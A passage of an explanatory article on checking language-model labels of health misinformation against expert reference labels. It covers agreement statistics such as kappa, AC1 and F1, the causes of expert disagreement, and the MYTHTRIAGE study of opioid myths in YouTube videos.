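# Labelling health misinformation with language models and checking the labels against experts

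## How a model's labels are checked against an expert's

Health misinformation is any health claim that is false, misleading or unsupported by current evidence. People post more of these claims on social media than any team of doctors could read, so researchers who want to know how common the claims are, or which ones people repeat, have begun to use large language models such as GPT and Claude to label them. The model takes a written instruction and a post, and returns a category for the post. A model used this way is a labelling model, and the full collection of posts or videos it labels is the corpus. To learn how far they can trust the model's categories, researchers ask clinicians or other experts to label a small share of the corpus and compare the two sets of labels. The experts' labels are the reference labels, which many papers call the gold standard.

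The definition ignores intent. Some writers use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes and call deliberate falsehoods "disinformation", but *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) counts both as misinformation because a post seldom reveals its author's intent. Researchers differ more over how much support a claim needs. The labelling guideline in *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) covers any "false, misleading, or unverified claim" about health. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer posts on Reddit, adds the condition that the claim may lead to harm. A remark that an untested supplement helps with tiredness is unverified, so it meets the broader definition, but an annotator who sees no harm in it could leave it out under the narrower one.

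### Why expert labels are scarce

Deciding whether a post meets such a definition takes medical knowledge, and medical experts are busy and expensive. Two projects from 2021, when researchers still trained a classifier for each topic, illustrate the work involved.

De Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Identifying the Prevalence of Web-Based Misinformation*, studied how often people repeat the myth that treating opioid addiction with medication such as methadone or buprenorphine merely replaces one drug with another. They collected nearly 20 million public posts from Twitter, YouTube, Reddit and Drugs-Forum, and public health experts labelled 2,400 of them. A random sample of that size would have contained only 10 to 22 examples of the myth, by the study's later estimate, so the team searched for posts whose wording resembled it. They took the 200 closest on each platform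 and added posts gathered in the same way for other myths as counter-examples. Even so, only 171 of the 2,400 posts expressed the myth. One expert labelled all the posts for a given myth. This kept the labels consistent, but no second expert checked them.

For *Active Annotation in Evaluating the Credibility of Web-Based Medical Information*, Nabożny, Balcerzak and colleagues (2021) had nine medical professionals, among them cardiologists, psychiatrists and paediatricians, label more than 10,000 single sentences as credible, not credible or neutral. The sentences came from 247 web articles on disputed subjects such as statins, vaccines and psychiatric drugs. The experts judged each sentence by whether they would tell a patient to trust it. The labelling cost under US$7,000, or roughly 66 cents a sentence. The experts labelled about 18% of the sentences not credible, so they spent most of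 their paid time on sentences with nothing wrong in them.

Nabożny and colleagues looked for ways to waste less of the experts' time. They grouped similar sentences and moved the groups with many sentences labelled non-credible to the front of the queue. Once the experts had labelled about 1,000 sentences to start the process, this reordering would have shown them 29% more non-credible sentences in the first fifth of the collection. Relying on website quality certificates instead of expert reading worked less well. Of the sentences from websites with a recognised certificate, 18% were not credible, the same rate as in the whole collection, though the team takes the figure as a sign that certification works.

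Expert labels also contain mistakes. Nabożny and colleagues reviewed the 394 statin sentences that experts had labelled "not credible" and discarded 72 of the labels (18%) because the experts had broken the labelling rules. One of the discarded labels was on a question, and another was on a correct account of how statins work. The review covered only the "not credible" labels, so the number of non-credible sentences wrongly labelled credible is unknown.

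### From a category to a labelled corpus

A prompted language model doesn't need the thousands of training examples that a classifier had to learn from. Researchers still need reference labels to check its output, and the steps for producing them now follow a fairly standard order.

Researchers first choose what to label. They may look for one myth, as in the opioid study, give a yes-or-no label for the presence of misinformation, or answer a longer set of questions. Pessianzadeh and colleagues ask seven questions about each cancer post, including what kind of misinformation it contains, how risky it is and whether the writer accepts, rejects or questions the claim. A yes-or-no label is easiest to apply, but Sun and colleagues point out that it works badly for half-truths such as "Vitamin C cures the common cold", which exaggerates a real link between vitamin C and the immune system.

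The next step is the codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. It matters more with a language model than with human annotators, because annotators can ask a supervisor and the model has only the text. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) therefore treats the codebook as the main way to control quality. The codebook has to settle questions in advance, such as whether a label records the truth of a claim or its likely effect on a reader. For example, experts rated one of the statin sentences not credible. It was about statins depleting the body of coenzyme Q10, a substance that some people take as a supplement. The sentence was mostly true, but it could lead a patient to stop treatment.

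*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure for improving a codebook. Researchers code a small random sample by hand, check how often the rules give a clear answer, and revise them. Several language models then label further samples, and people review the texts on which the models disagree, since those are the most likely to expose a vague rule. The researchers drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. Revision without any reference labels is unreliable. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* describes an experiment in which 20 people repeatedly rewrote their prompts with no such labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy of their labels.

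Advice on sampling conflicts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) favours balance across the categories, so that the common ones do not dominate the test. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* takes its agreement figures from a random subset of the corpus. Because misinformation is rare, a random sample of practical size may contain too few cases for a meaningful test. A balanced sample has plenty of cases but no longer resembles the corpus. Most health studies accept this drawback and use an enriched sample, deliberately filled with likely misinformation. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had one language model pick out suspect posts and three more vote on them, then drew 200 posts that the models agreed were misinformation and 200 that they agreed were not. This excluded posts on which the models disagreed, which are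 presumably the hard ones.

The experts then label the sample, ideally without seeing each other's answers. In the cancer study, two specialists labelled all 400 posts, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. Other teams take a majority vote, and some have only one expert label each item.

After that the researchers write the prompt, which contains the task and the definitions. A prompt that also includes labelled examples is called few-shot, and one without them is zero-shot. The examples must not come from the posts used for scoring, or the score will include answers the model has already seen. Pessianzadeh and colleagues set aside ten posts for examples and scored the models on the other 390. In an older study, De Choudhury and colleagues generated synthetic examples because they had too few real ones, and their description puts this step before the division into training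 and test posts. If they did work in that order, synthetic examples blended from test posts may have ended up in the training data, which would make the test scores too high.

Once a model has a satisfactory score, researchers use it to label the corpus. In the cancer study, the model labelled 133,813 posts that no expert had labelled. Any conclusions the researchers draw from those labels assume that the model's errors in the corpus are similar to its errors in the sample.

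### The scores, worked out on 200 posts

Suppose that experts have labelled 200 posts and found misinformation in 40 of them, and that a model has then labelled the same posts.

| | Model: misinformation | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: misinformation | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Experts: other | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The model and the experts give the same label to 32 + 144 = 176 of the 200 posts, a raw agreement (or accuracy) of 0.88. That is only 0.08 higher than the accuracy of a model that calls every post "other", which would be right on 160 posts (0.80) without finding any false claims.

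Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true misinformation that the model flags, here 32 of 40, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of all other posts that the model does not flag, here 144 of 160, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are misinformation, here 32 of 48, or 0.67. A third of the model's flags are wrong, although its specificity looks high, because there are four times as many posts without misinformation as with it.

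F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either of them is low. For the misinformation category it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), about 0.73. The same calculation for the "other" category gives 0.92. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.83. Some papers instead report weighted F1, in which each category counts in proportion to its size. Here weighted F1 is 0.88, because the large, easy "other" category dominates, so comparing a macro F1 from one study with a weighted F1 from another is misleading. The model that labels everything "other" has a macro F1 of 0.44.

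Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. The experts put 20% of posts in the misinformation category and the model 24%. Had each handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656 of the posts. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

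A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and serves much the same purpose, and it can be used with several raters and missing labels. Researchers use both measures to compare experts with each other and with the model. They often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch, the statisticians who proposed these bands, acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary.

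Some of these scores carry over from the sample to the full corpus better than others, and precision falls as misinformation gets rarer, even if the model behaves the same way. The opioid classifier of De Choudhury and colleagues had an average precision of 0.85 and an average sensitivity of 0.91 across its two categories. About 7% of the 2,400 labelled posts behind those figures expressed the myth, whereas the classifier's estimates for posts on the platforms were between 0.4% and 0.9%.

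### Low kappa among raters who mostly agree

Kappa behaves oddly when nearly everything falls in one category. Here two experts label 200 posts from a source where misinformation is rare.

| | Expert B: misinformation | Expert B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: misinformation | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Expert A: other | 12 | 172 | 184 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

They agree on 176 posts, so raw agreement is 0.88, the same as between the model and the experts above. But each of them calls 92% of posts "other", and two people who did that at random would agree 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853 of the time. The raw agreement is only slightly higher than that, so kappa is 0.18 instead of 0.65.

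Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), it appears once one category contains more than about 60% of the items. In the paper's data, three raters who classified 57 clinical trials agreed 84% of the time on one feature but had a kappa of 0.04.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, to avoid this problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two raters and two categories, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. This estimate is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the categories become more unbalanced. For the two experts, q is 0.08, so chance agreement is 0.147 and AC1 is (0.88 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) = 0.86. For the model and the experts in the earlier table, AC1 would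 be 0.82.

AC1 seems inappropriate for research on misinformation, where the rare category is the one the researcher is looking for, although Zec and colleagues suggest that it might always be appropriate. The experts' kappa is rightly low, because Expert B agreed with only four of the 16 posts that Expert A flagged. Two raters who each flagged 8% of posts at random would have an expected kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.83, close to the real pair's 0.86. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. One pair saw ten patients and agreed that nine did not have paranoid personality disorder, but only one of the two clinicians diagnosed it in the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89, although the pair had not agreed on a single case of the disorder. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, count this in AC1's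 favour.

Kappa and AC1 are more useful together, and Pessianzadeh and colleagues report both for their two cancer specialists. The specialists agreed well on whether a post contained misinformation, with a kappa of 0.85 and an AC1 of 0.90. On whether it concerned screening or treatment, kappa was 0.48 and AC1 0.70, a gap that suggests lopsided categories account for part of the low kappa. On how risky the misinformation was, kappa was 0.30 and AC1 0.32. The specialists probably differed about risk, since uneven categories cannot explain the low kappa here. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the verbal bands for kappa do not apply to AC1, so an AC1 of 0.70 is not "substantial" agreement in the sense of Landis and Koch.

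### How often experts did the checking

Comparing a model's output with stored labels is a weaker check than having an expert read the output, because only the expert can notice when a stored label is wrong. Expert review was rare until recently. Sun and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, published between 2020 and late 2024, on using language technology against medical errors, misinformation and the false statements that models generate. Seven of the studies classified posts, articles or claims as misinformation or not without retrieving evidence. According to the review, none of the seven had an expert evaluate the output, though some had used human labels. In one, two medical students had annotated Reddit posts about tanning and essential oils, and in another, three trained annotators had voted on Instagram posts about vaccines.

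The verdict is also slightly too strong. The review later describes a study in which sleep specialists assessed how ChatGPT and Google Bard handled 20 common myths about sleep, so the count is probably one in seven. The seven studies also don't cover the whole field, because where many papers had used similar methods on similar material, Sun and colleagues picked one at random. Among the 13 studies that checked claims against retrieved evidence, two involved experts in the evaluation.

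Espinosa and Salathé (2024) made an early comparison of language models, experts and paid members of the public in *Use of large language models as a scalable approach*. They took 1,000 random English tweets about vaccination and asked whether each author's stance was positive, neutral or negative. Stance is related to misinformation but is not the same thing, since a person can oppose a vaccine without saying anything false. Espinosa and Salathé, both public health experts, supplied the reference labels with a professional annotator and an administrator from their laboratory. Another 467 people labelled the same tweets on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk for four cents a tweet. Six language models, now long out of date, also labelled them, each with up to eight prompts.

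The crowd workers did badly on negative tweets, which mattered most. Their sensitivity for these tweets was 0.08, so they missed eleven out of twelve, while their specificity was 0.99. Several models did better than the crowd overall. But 74% of the 756 tweets on which at least three of the four experts agreed were neutral, and only GPT-4 was more accurate on this set than a rule that called every tweet neutral. Some of GPT-4's lead may come from the prompts. Espinosa and Salathé built the later prompts from a random sample of 100 tweets, adding the tweets that a model got wrong as examples for the next round, and they don't mention removing those tweets from the final scoring.

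The experts' labels varied a great deal. One public health expert labelled 87% of the tweets neutral, and the other labelled 46% of the same tweets neutral. The four experts split two against two on 214 tweets, and the researchers picked one of the two labels at random for each. No method can reliably predict a random choice, so the best expected accuracy on those tweets was about 0.5, and GPT-4's best prompt reached 0.52.

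## Patients' claims that five clinical experts could not agree on

The vaccine experts saw only the text of a tweet. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts saw the patient's whole post, a plain statement of the claim in it, and abstracts of ten clinical trials that might show whether the claim was true, but they still gave conflicting verdicts.

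The study was about automatic fact-checkers, programs that take a claim, search for evidence and return a verdict such as "supports" or "refutes". To find out the best performance such a program could achieve, Joseph and colleagues had people do the job under favourable conditions. No language model gave a verdict, but the result matters for labelling models because researchers score those models against expert verdicts of this kind.

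### How the experts reached a verdict

The researchers hired the five experts from 117 applicants on the freelance site Upwork. All five had experience reviewing medical articles. They earned between $22 and $35 an hour and spent about 20 minutes on each claim. The 100 verdicts cost $1,432, or about $14 each, roughly twenty times what Nabożny and colleagues paid per sentence.

The claims came from RedHOT, a collection of 22,000 posts from Reddit forums on 24 health conditions. A claim in RedHOT is a statement that links an intervention, such as a drug or a food, to an outcome, often implicitly. Software searched a database of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and returned ten abstracts for each claim.

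The expert rated each abstract for relevance, judging separately whether the trial had studied the same kind of patient, the same intervention and the same outcome. If the abstract was relevant overall, the expert recorded whether it supported or refuted the claim, fully or in part. The expert then ranked the abstracts and gave a verdict based on them alone, with a written explanation. The possible verdicts were "Supports", "Partially Supports", "Inconclusive", "Partially Refutes", "Refutes" and "No Relevant Abstracts". The expert could also give a second verdict drawing on their own clinical knowledge, using the same labels except that "No Expert Opinion" replaced "No Relevant Abstracts".

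Each expert judged 20 claims in three rounds, ten in the first and five in each of the others. The group spent four hours in meetings, discussing disagreements and revising the guidelines. Agreement was still low in the second round, so the researchers changed the task substantially before the third. They used a language model to remove claims that no trial could test, spelled out the patients, intervention and outcome in each remaining claim, and improved the search. These are the kappas from the third round:

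| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the trial studied the same intervention | 0.714 |
| Whether it studied the same kind of patient | 0.416 |
| Whether it measured the same outcome | 0.200 |
| Whether the abstract was relevant overall | 0.155 |
| Whether the abstract supported the claim | 0.170 |
| Verdict on the claim, from the abstracts | 0.124 |
| Verdict on the claim, from clinical knowledge | −0.184 |

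The researchers had considered 0.5 a reasonable target. The experts usually agreed on whether a trial had tested the same drug, but they agreed much less on whether the trial was relevant to what the patient had written.

### Why the experts disagreed

Joseph and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to gaps in the evidence. One member of an epilepsy forum asked whether grapefruit interacts with the drugs oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam, adding "I believe it may make those medications work differently, but I am not sure." No randomised trial has examined this, and one may never be feasible. Other claims name no intervention, or name one that would be unethical to test, such as smoking, or one that would be of too little use to medicine for anyone to run a trial.

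The problem lies as much in the choice of evidence as in the claims. Doctors consider the link between smoking and lung cancer verifiable, although nobody has run a randomised trial of smoking. A pharmacist might answer the grapefruit question from knowledge of how the body breaks down each drug. Joseph and colleagues accept that fact-checkers should also use weaker kinds of evidence, such as cohort studies and case reports, provided they tell the reader how weak it is.

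Vague wording also caused disagreement. On an ADHD forum, a user wrote that their medication, methylphenidate, "kind of stops working" in the last ten days of the menstrual cycle. Their doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, and the user wondered about herbs "proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". Some of the experts took "regulating" to mean easing the symptoms of menstruation, and others took it to mean skipping menstruation. The experts thought the user was wrong to believe that the cycle affects the medication, but they disagreed about whether a verdict on the herbs should take that into account. A verdict of "true" on the herbs would have left that belief unchallenged and done nothing for the user's real concern, the ADHD. Joseph and colleagues cite no study for the experts' view that the belief was wrong, so it rests on clinical opinion, the basis on which the five agreed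 least.

The researchers' last explanation for the disagreement is that the labels are subjective. For example, a member of a cystic fibrosis forum had read that pineapple juice helps with sinus trouble. If the claim is that the juice works within days, it is false. But one expert might consider it a small exaggeration, since the juice may help slowly, while another might consider it a dangerous promise that could keep someone from proper treatment. In the meetings, experts often accepted each other's written explanations as valid but still disagreed about how severe the inaccuracy was.

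### What the final round can support

The kappa of 0.124 for the verdicts comes from only five claims, all from the ADHD and cystic fibrosis forums. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most verdicts carry the same label (the kappa paradox), and 20 of the 25 verdicts here were "No Relevant Abstracts". If the experts had chosen that label 24 times out of 25, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, would have been −0.04.

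All five experts chose "No Relevant Abstracts" for three of the claims, which accounts for 15 of the 20 such verdicts. The other two claims received five such verdicts and five of other kinds. If the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, the published value of 0.124 is possible only if the experts split three to two on each of these two claims over whether any abstract was relevant. In that case, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 70% of the time, compared with the 66% expected by chance.

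So the disagreement in the final round was mostly about relevance. Only five of the 25 verdicts concerned whether a claim was true, too few to show that clinicians cannot agree on the truth of a health claim. The search may also have contributed to the disagreement. When the researchers tested eight ways of retrieving abstracts, a medical expert rated the results on a scale where 1 meant irrelevant and 2 somewhat relevant, and no method averaged more than 1.7 for overall relevance. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have missed the best trials, and they warn against generalising from the agreement figures.

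Fleiss' kappa for clinical knowledge was −0.184. With five raters, the lowest possible value is −0.25, which occurs when every claim receives the same mix of labels, so the experts' labels depended very little on which claim they were judging. But the −0.184 also comes from five claims, and an expert who chose "No Expert Opinion" counted as disagreeing with one who gave a verdict.

Two findings are more reliable than the verdicts. The relevance ratings rest on 50 abstracts, although one label may have dominated there too. And in the second round, the experts disagreed about trials that did exist. A patient with kidney inflammation caused by lupus wrote that their doctor wanted to treat it with the steroid prednisone. One expert concluded that the abstracts supported the claim, two that they partly supported it, and one that they partly refuted it. Another found no relevant abstracts, because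 every patient in every trial had received prednisone and so no trial had tested its effect. A sixth wrote mainly about a different drug. (Joseph and colleagues reproduce six explanations, although they describe a team of five.) Some of this confusion was avoidable, since the post mentioned two drugs and the experts had not been told which to judge. The researchers fixed that before the third round, but no instructions could resolve the objection that the trials had no comparison group without prednisone.

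### Disagreement in larger samples

The proposed causes can be checked against a much larger set of judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers to health questions met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians had separately marked which questions lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and the disagreement rate on those was 28.0%, compared with 13.2% where they had found no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain.

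These figures support Joseph and colleagues on vague wording. They give less support to the idea that each expert has a personal standard of truth, because consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. That figure would not capture a physician who is strict on one subject and lenient on another. Missing context also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured here because no physician graded the same case twice.

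### Labelling narrower claims

Joseph and colleagues may have chosen unusually awkward claims. There is good evidence that researchers can get consistent labels if they define a narrow claim in advance. The cancer specialists in the study by Pessianzadeh and colleagues agreed well when they judged only whether a post contained misinformation. In *Development and validation of a multi-agent AI pipeline for automated credibility assessment*, two public health researchers scored 20 claims about tobacco and reached a kappa of 0.74, although six needed a third reviewer because the two scores were more than 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

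Agreement is higher still when someone has already found the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators checked claims from language models' answers for about $7.50 per claim. Two more annotators then relabelled 50 of the claims using the passage on which the original judgement was based, and all three labels matched on 94% of them. But the two relabellers did not have to decide which evidence was relevant to the claim, which is the step where Joseph and colleagues' experts disagreed.

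Clear definitions also don't guarantee agreement if an expert doesn't apply them. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of language models that advise on cancer treatment, had two oncologists label the same 50 cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. One matched the study's reference labels on all 50 cases, while the other matched them on 34 (kappa 0.553), possibly because this oncologist judged by preferred clinical practice instead of strictly applying the definitions. This oncologist recognised 19 of the 20 unsupported cases but only one of the ten that lacked sufficient information. That category is the closest to "No Relevant Abstracts", so clinicians may find it harder to agree that evidence is missing than that a claim is wrong.

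Consistent labels are not necessarily valid. Vraga and Bode define misinformation as information that is incorrect according to the best evidence that the relevant experts have at the time, a definition that *Health misinformation*, the protocol for a study of the concept, quotes with approval. It works for the myth that methadone merely replaces one drug with another, because there is evidence on the question and experts largely agree about it, but it gives no answer for the grapefruit post. Under broader definitions that include unsupported claims, annotators could agree perfectly and still wrongly label a patient's cautious question about a possible drug interaction as misinformation because nobody has run the trial. *Defining Health Misinformation* reports that researchers also sometimes use the term for opinions that they consider undesirable, whether or not these are false.

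A true-or-false label is therefore reasonable for a specific claim with evidence for or against it. For posts like those in the Reddit study, the codebook needs at least a separate category for unverifiable claims and a rule for whether a question counts as a claim.

### Conversation as an alternative

Joseph and colleagues conclude, more radically, that a fact-checker should hold a conversation, as a doctor does. It would ask the ADHD patient what "regulating" means and why the cycle matters, look for evidence, and steer the patient towards a related question that trials have answered. If no such question existed, it would decline to give a verdict. Where experts differ, it would present several views. They did not build or test such a system.

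Later work suggests that it would be hard to build. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, each containing a mistaken assumption that clinicians had corrected before giving advice. Language models often answered the questions as asked. One woman with diabetes and a red, injured toe asked how to remove a splinter. The models warned about infection but then explained how to remove the splinter, although she needed urgent care in person.

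In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose between asking a clarifying question and giving a correction. On their main dataset, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 0.57 for the quality of its corrections when it responded straight away and 0.72 when it had learned when to ask. A simpler system that always asked a fixed set of questions scored 0.71, so most of the gain came from asking questions rather than learning when to ask. With a different base model, Gemma, the trained system made more factual errors than the version that responded straight away (a rate of 0.09 against 0.04). Another language model played the patients and a third gave the scores, so it is unknown whether real patients would benefit.

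Even a good conversational system would not solve the problem for researchers who label a corpus, because they can't question people who wrote their posts years ago. They could adapt a suggestion by Joseph and colleagues, who describe a program that lists the possible readings of a vague claim and checks each one. The vagueness matters only if the readings lead to different verdicts, in which case the researcher knows that a single label would be arbitrary.

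### Expert disagreement as a limit on scores

When experts disagree, anyone judged against them will score lower. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this as tosses of a biased coin. If a share p of experts favours the majority label for an item, another expert with the same training will choose that label with probability p, which is also that expert's expected accuracy. If p is 0.6 for each of 100 items, the probability that this expert matches the majority on at least 80 is about 1 in 60,000. If p is 0.9, it is 99%.

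A rare category makes matters worse. If m is the share of items in the category, then the expert's expected F1 for it is

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

For an expert with a p of 0.9, the formula gives an F1 score of 0.90 when half of the posts are misinformation, 0.64 when a tenth are, and 0.15 when one in a hundred is. The last figure is probably too low for social media. The formula assumes that experts disagree with the majority equally often on every kind of post, but few experts would label an ordinary post, such as a photograph of food, as misinformation.

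Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each image, and their majority label was the reference for judging three other radiologists. The three had an average accuracy of 0.95 when at least four of the five agreed, and 0.63 when the five split three to two. The researchers also tested how well language models could tell whether an X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube. On the unanimous images, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98, more than 22 points above that of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the disputed images, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 and the language models appeared slightly better, at about 0.76. The researchers recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, since an average over all the items can make a weak model appear as good as an expert.

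The limit is less strict for a model than for an individual expert. Suppose that 60% of all qualified experts would call a post misinformation. A model that always predicts the more common opinion will match a single expert 60% of the time. It will match the majority of a panel of five 68% of the time, because a panel's majority is more predictable than one person's view. If 80% of experts share the opinion, the figures are 80% and 94%. A model can therefore agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, without knowing more medicine. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that, in one set of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while the physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time.

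The choice of reference labels can matter more than the choice of model. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The paper first scored GPT-5 on the passages where all the initial annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, had agreed. The annotators had found errors in only six of these 1,339 passages, and GPT-5's precision was 2%. Medical experts then ruled on the disputed passages, and the precision of the same GPT-5 output rose to 90%. The second figure overstates the model's precision, because its flags helped determine which passages the experts reviewed, and the experts saw its comments before making their final decisions. The experts' rulings weren't a reliable standard either. Where two experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's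 alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.05 because they judged nearly all of the passages to be wrong.

One way around this problem is to compare a model with several experts instead of treating any one set of labels as the truth. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes relative measures of precision and recall that account for how much the experts differ from one another. One model's results could change severalfold depending on which expert it was compared with, and the experts' answers varied more than any model's.

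That steadiness is a drawback for researchers who want to use a model to estimate how divided clinicians are. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians and 12 language models made decisions about the same clinical cases. The typical case split the physicians roughly 72 to 28. When the researchers put each case to each model ten times, 11 of the 12 models typically gave the same answer every time. A model's answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians most than on the others.

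## Opioid myths on YouTube: a cheap model, a costly model and 310 expert-labelled videos

In *MYTHTRIAGE*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) chose in advance eight myths about opioid addiction, and six clinical researchers labelled 310 YouTube videos for them. The team used these labels to test a cheap way of labelling another 164,085 videos. A small model labels most of them and passes the doubtful cases to GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

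### Eight myths and the experts who looked for them

Five of the myths came from an earlier paper by ElSherief, Sumner and colleagues, *Identification of Myths and Misinformation About Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder*. For that paper, two clinicians and an epidemiologist read 800 social media posts whose wording resembled known myths and found further myths, such as the belief that addiction is not a disease. Jung and colleagues added three myths from clinical sources. Major health organisations recognise all eight as false, and the six clinical researchers confirmed them as myths.

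| Myth | Experts' agreement (alpha) | Sample videos supporting it | Sample videos opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication merely replaces one drug with another | 0.78 | 70 | 94 |
| Addiction is self-imposed, not a treatable disease | 0.69 | 61 | 118 |
| The goal of treatment is abstinence from all opioids | 0.73 | 79 | 92 |
| Only people with certain characteristics are vulnerable | 0.69 | 16 | 50 |
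| Physical dependence is the same as addiction | 0.77 | 42 | 60 |
| Detoxification ("cold turkey") is effective | 0.67 | 69 | 97 |
| People should take medication only briefly | 0.69 | 66 | 59 |
| Kratom is a safe, non-addictive alternative to opioids | 0.81 | 19 | 9 |

The team searched YouTube for 73 popular search phrases about opioids and their treatment, such as "fentanyl crisis" and "how to take suboxone", and collected the first ten results under each of the site's four sorting options. This gave 2,893 results and 1,776 different videos. From each video they then followed YouTube's top four recommendations, five levels deep, which produced 342,707 recommendations and a corpus of 164,085 different videos.

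The 310 videos the experts labelled are an enriched sample of the search results. GPT-4o gave each search video a preliminary label, and the team drew evenly across the labels. Only 13 of the 310 were unrelated to opioids. But the team later tested GPT-4o on these same videos, which its own labels had helped select. If GPT-4o missed a myth, the video went into one of the large neutral or irrelevant groups, from which the team drew a smaller share. Videos with missed myths are therefore probably rarer in the sample than in the search results, which would make GPT-4o look better at finding myths than it is.

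The six experts researched addiction and recovery at a US medical school. One had a doctorate, four had master's degrees and one was an undergraduate research assistant. They read each video's title and description, then read the transcript or watched the video, often at double speed. They decided whether the video supported a myth, opposed one, was neutral or was irrelevant. If it supported or opposed a myth, they named the myths and quoted a passage as evidence.

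Jung and colleagues count 2,480 labels, one for each myth on each video, but the experts did not decide each one separately. A myth they didn't name apparently counted as neutral, so the labels don't show whether a myth was absent or an expert overlooked it.

All six experts labelled the first 20 videos, groups of three labelled the next 80, and pairs labelled the remaining 210. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 over all the labels but lower for five of the eight individual myths. When every expert agreed, their label became the reference label. Otherwise the study's first author, who was outside the clinical group, read the experts' notes, watched the video and decided. In the cancer study, an oncologist settled the disputes. The hardest reference labels in the opioid study therefore depend on one researcher's judgement, and Jung and colleagues don't report how many there were.

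### GPT-4o with five worked examples

The team asked GPT-4o about one myth at a time. In the prompt, they told the model to act as a public health expert, defined the myth, and described the three possible labels (supports, opposes and neither). They then gave it five example videos with the correct labels and the reasons for them, followed by the title, description, transcript and tags of the video to be labelled. GPT-4o had to return a label, a short quotation from the video and a justification. The five examples came from the experts' videos, so the team scored the model only on the other 305.

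GPT-4o's macro F1 was between 0.82 and 0.87 on each of the eight myths, and its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.98. The examples made a large difference. For the myth that dependence is the same as addiction, they raised its macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.82. People often use the two words interchangeably, so a model may need examples of how the experts distinguish them.

Nine other models did worse, some only slightly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the cheaper models, scored 0.86 on both the replacement myth and the kratom myth, where GPT-4o scored 0.87. But on the myth that only certain people are vulnerable, Haiku scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.82. Testing on one myth would therefore have been a poor guide to a model's performance on the others, even though all eight concern the same illness and the same kind of video.

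### Training a small model on the large one's labels

Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken 1.3 million calls to GPT-4o, because each of the 164,085 videos needs eight labels. The team could not afford that, and the 310 expert-labelled videos were too few to train a small model directly, so they used distillation, which means training a small, cheap model on labels produced by a larger one.

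GPT-4o labelled the 1,466 search videos that the experts had not seen. According to *MYTHTRIAGE*, the description SocialCompUW published with its models, the team used 1,173 of these videos for training and 293 for validation, to choose settings. The small model was DeBERTa, which classifies text but does not generate it. It has 186 million parameters, few enough to run on one rented graphics processor. The team trained a separate DeBERTa for each myth.

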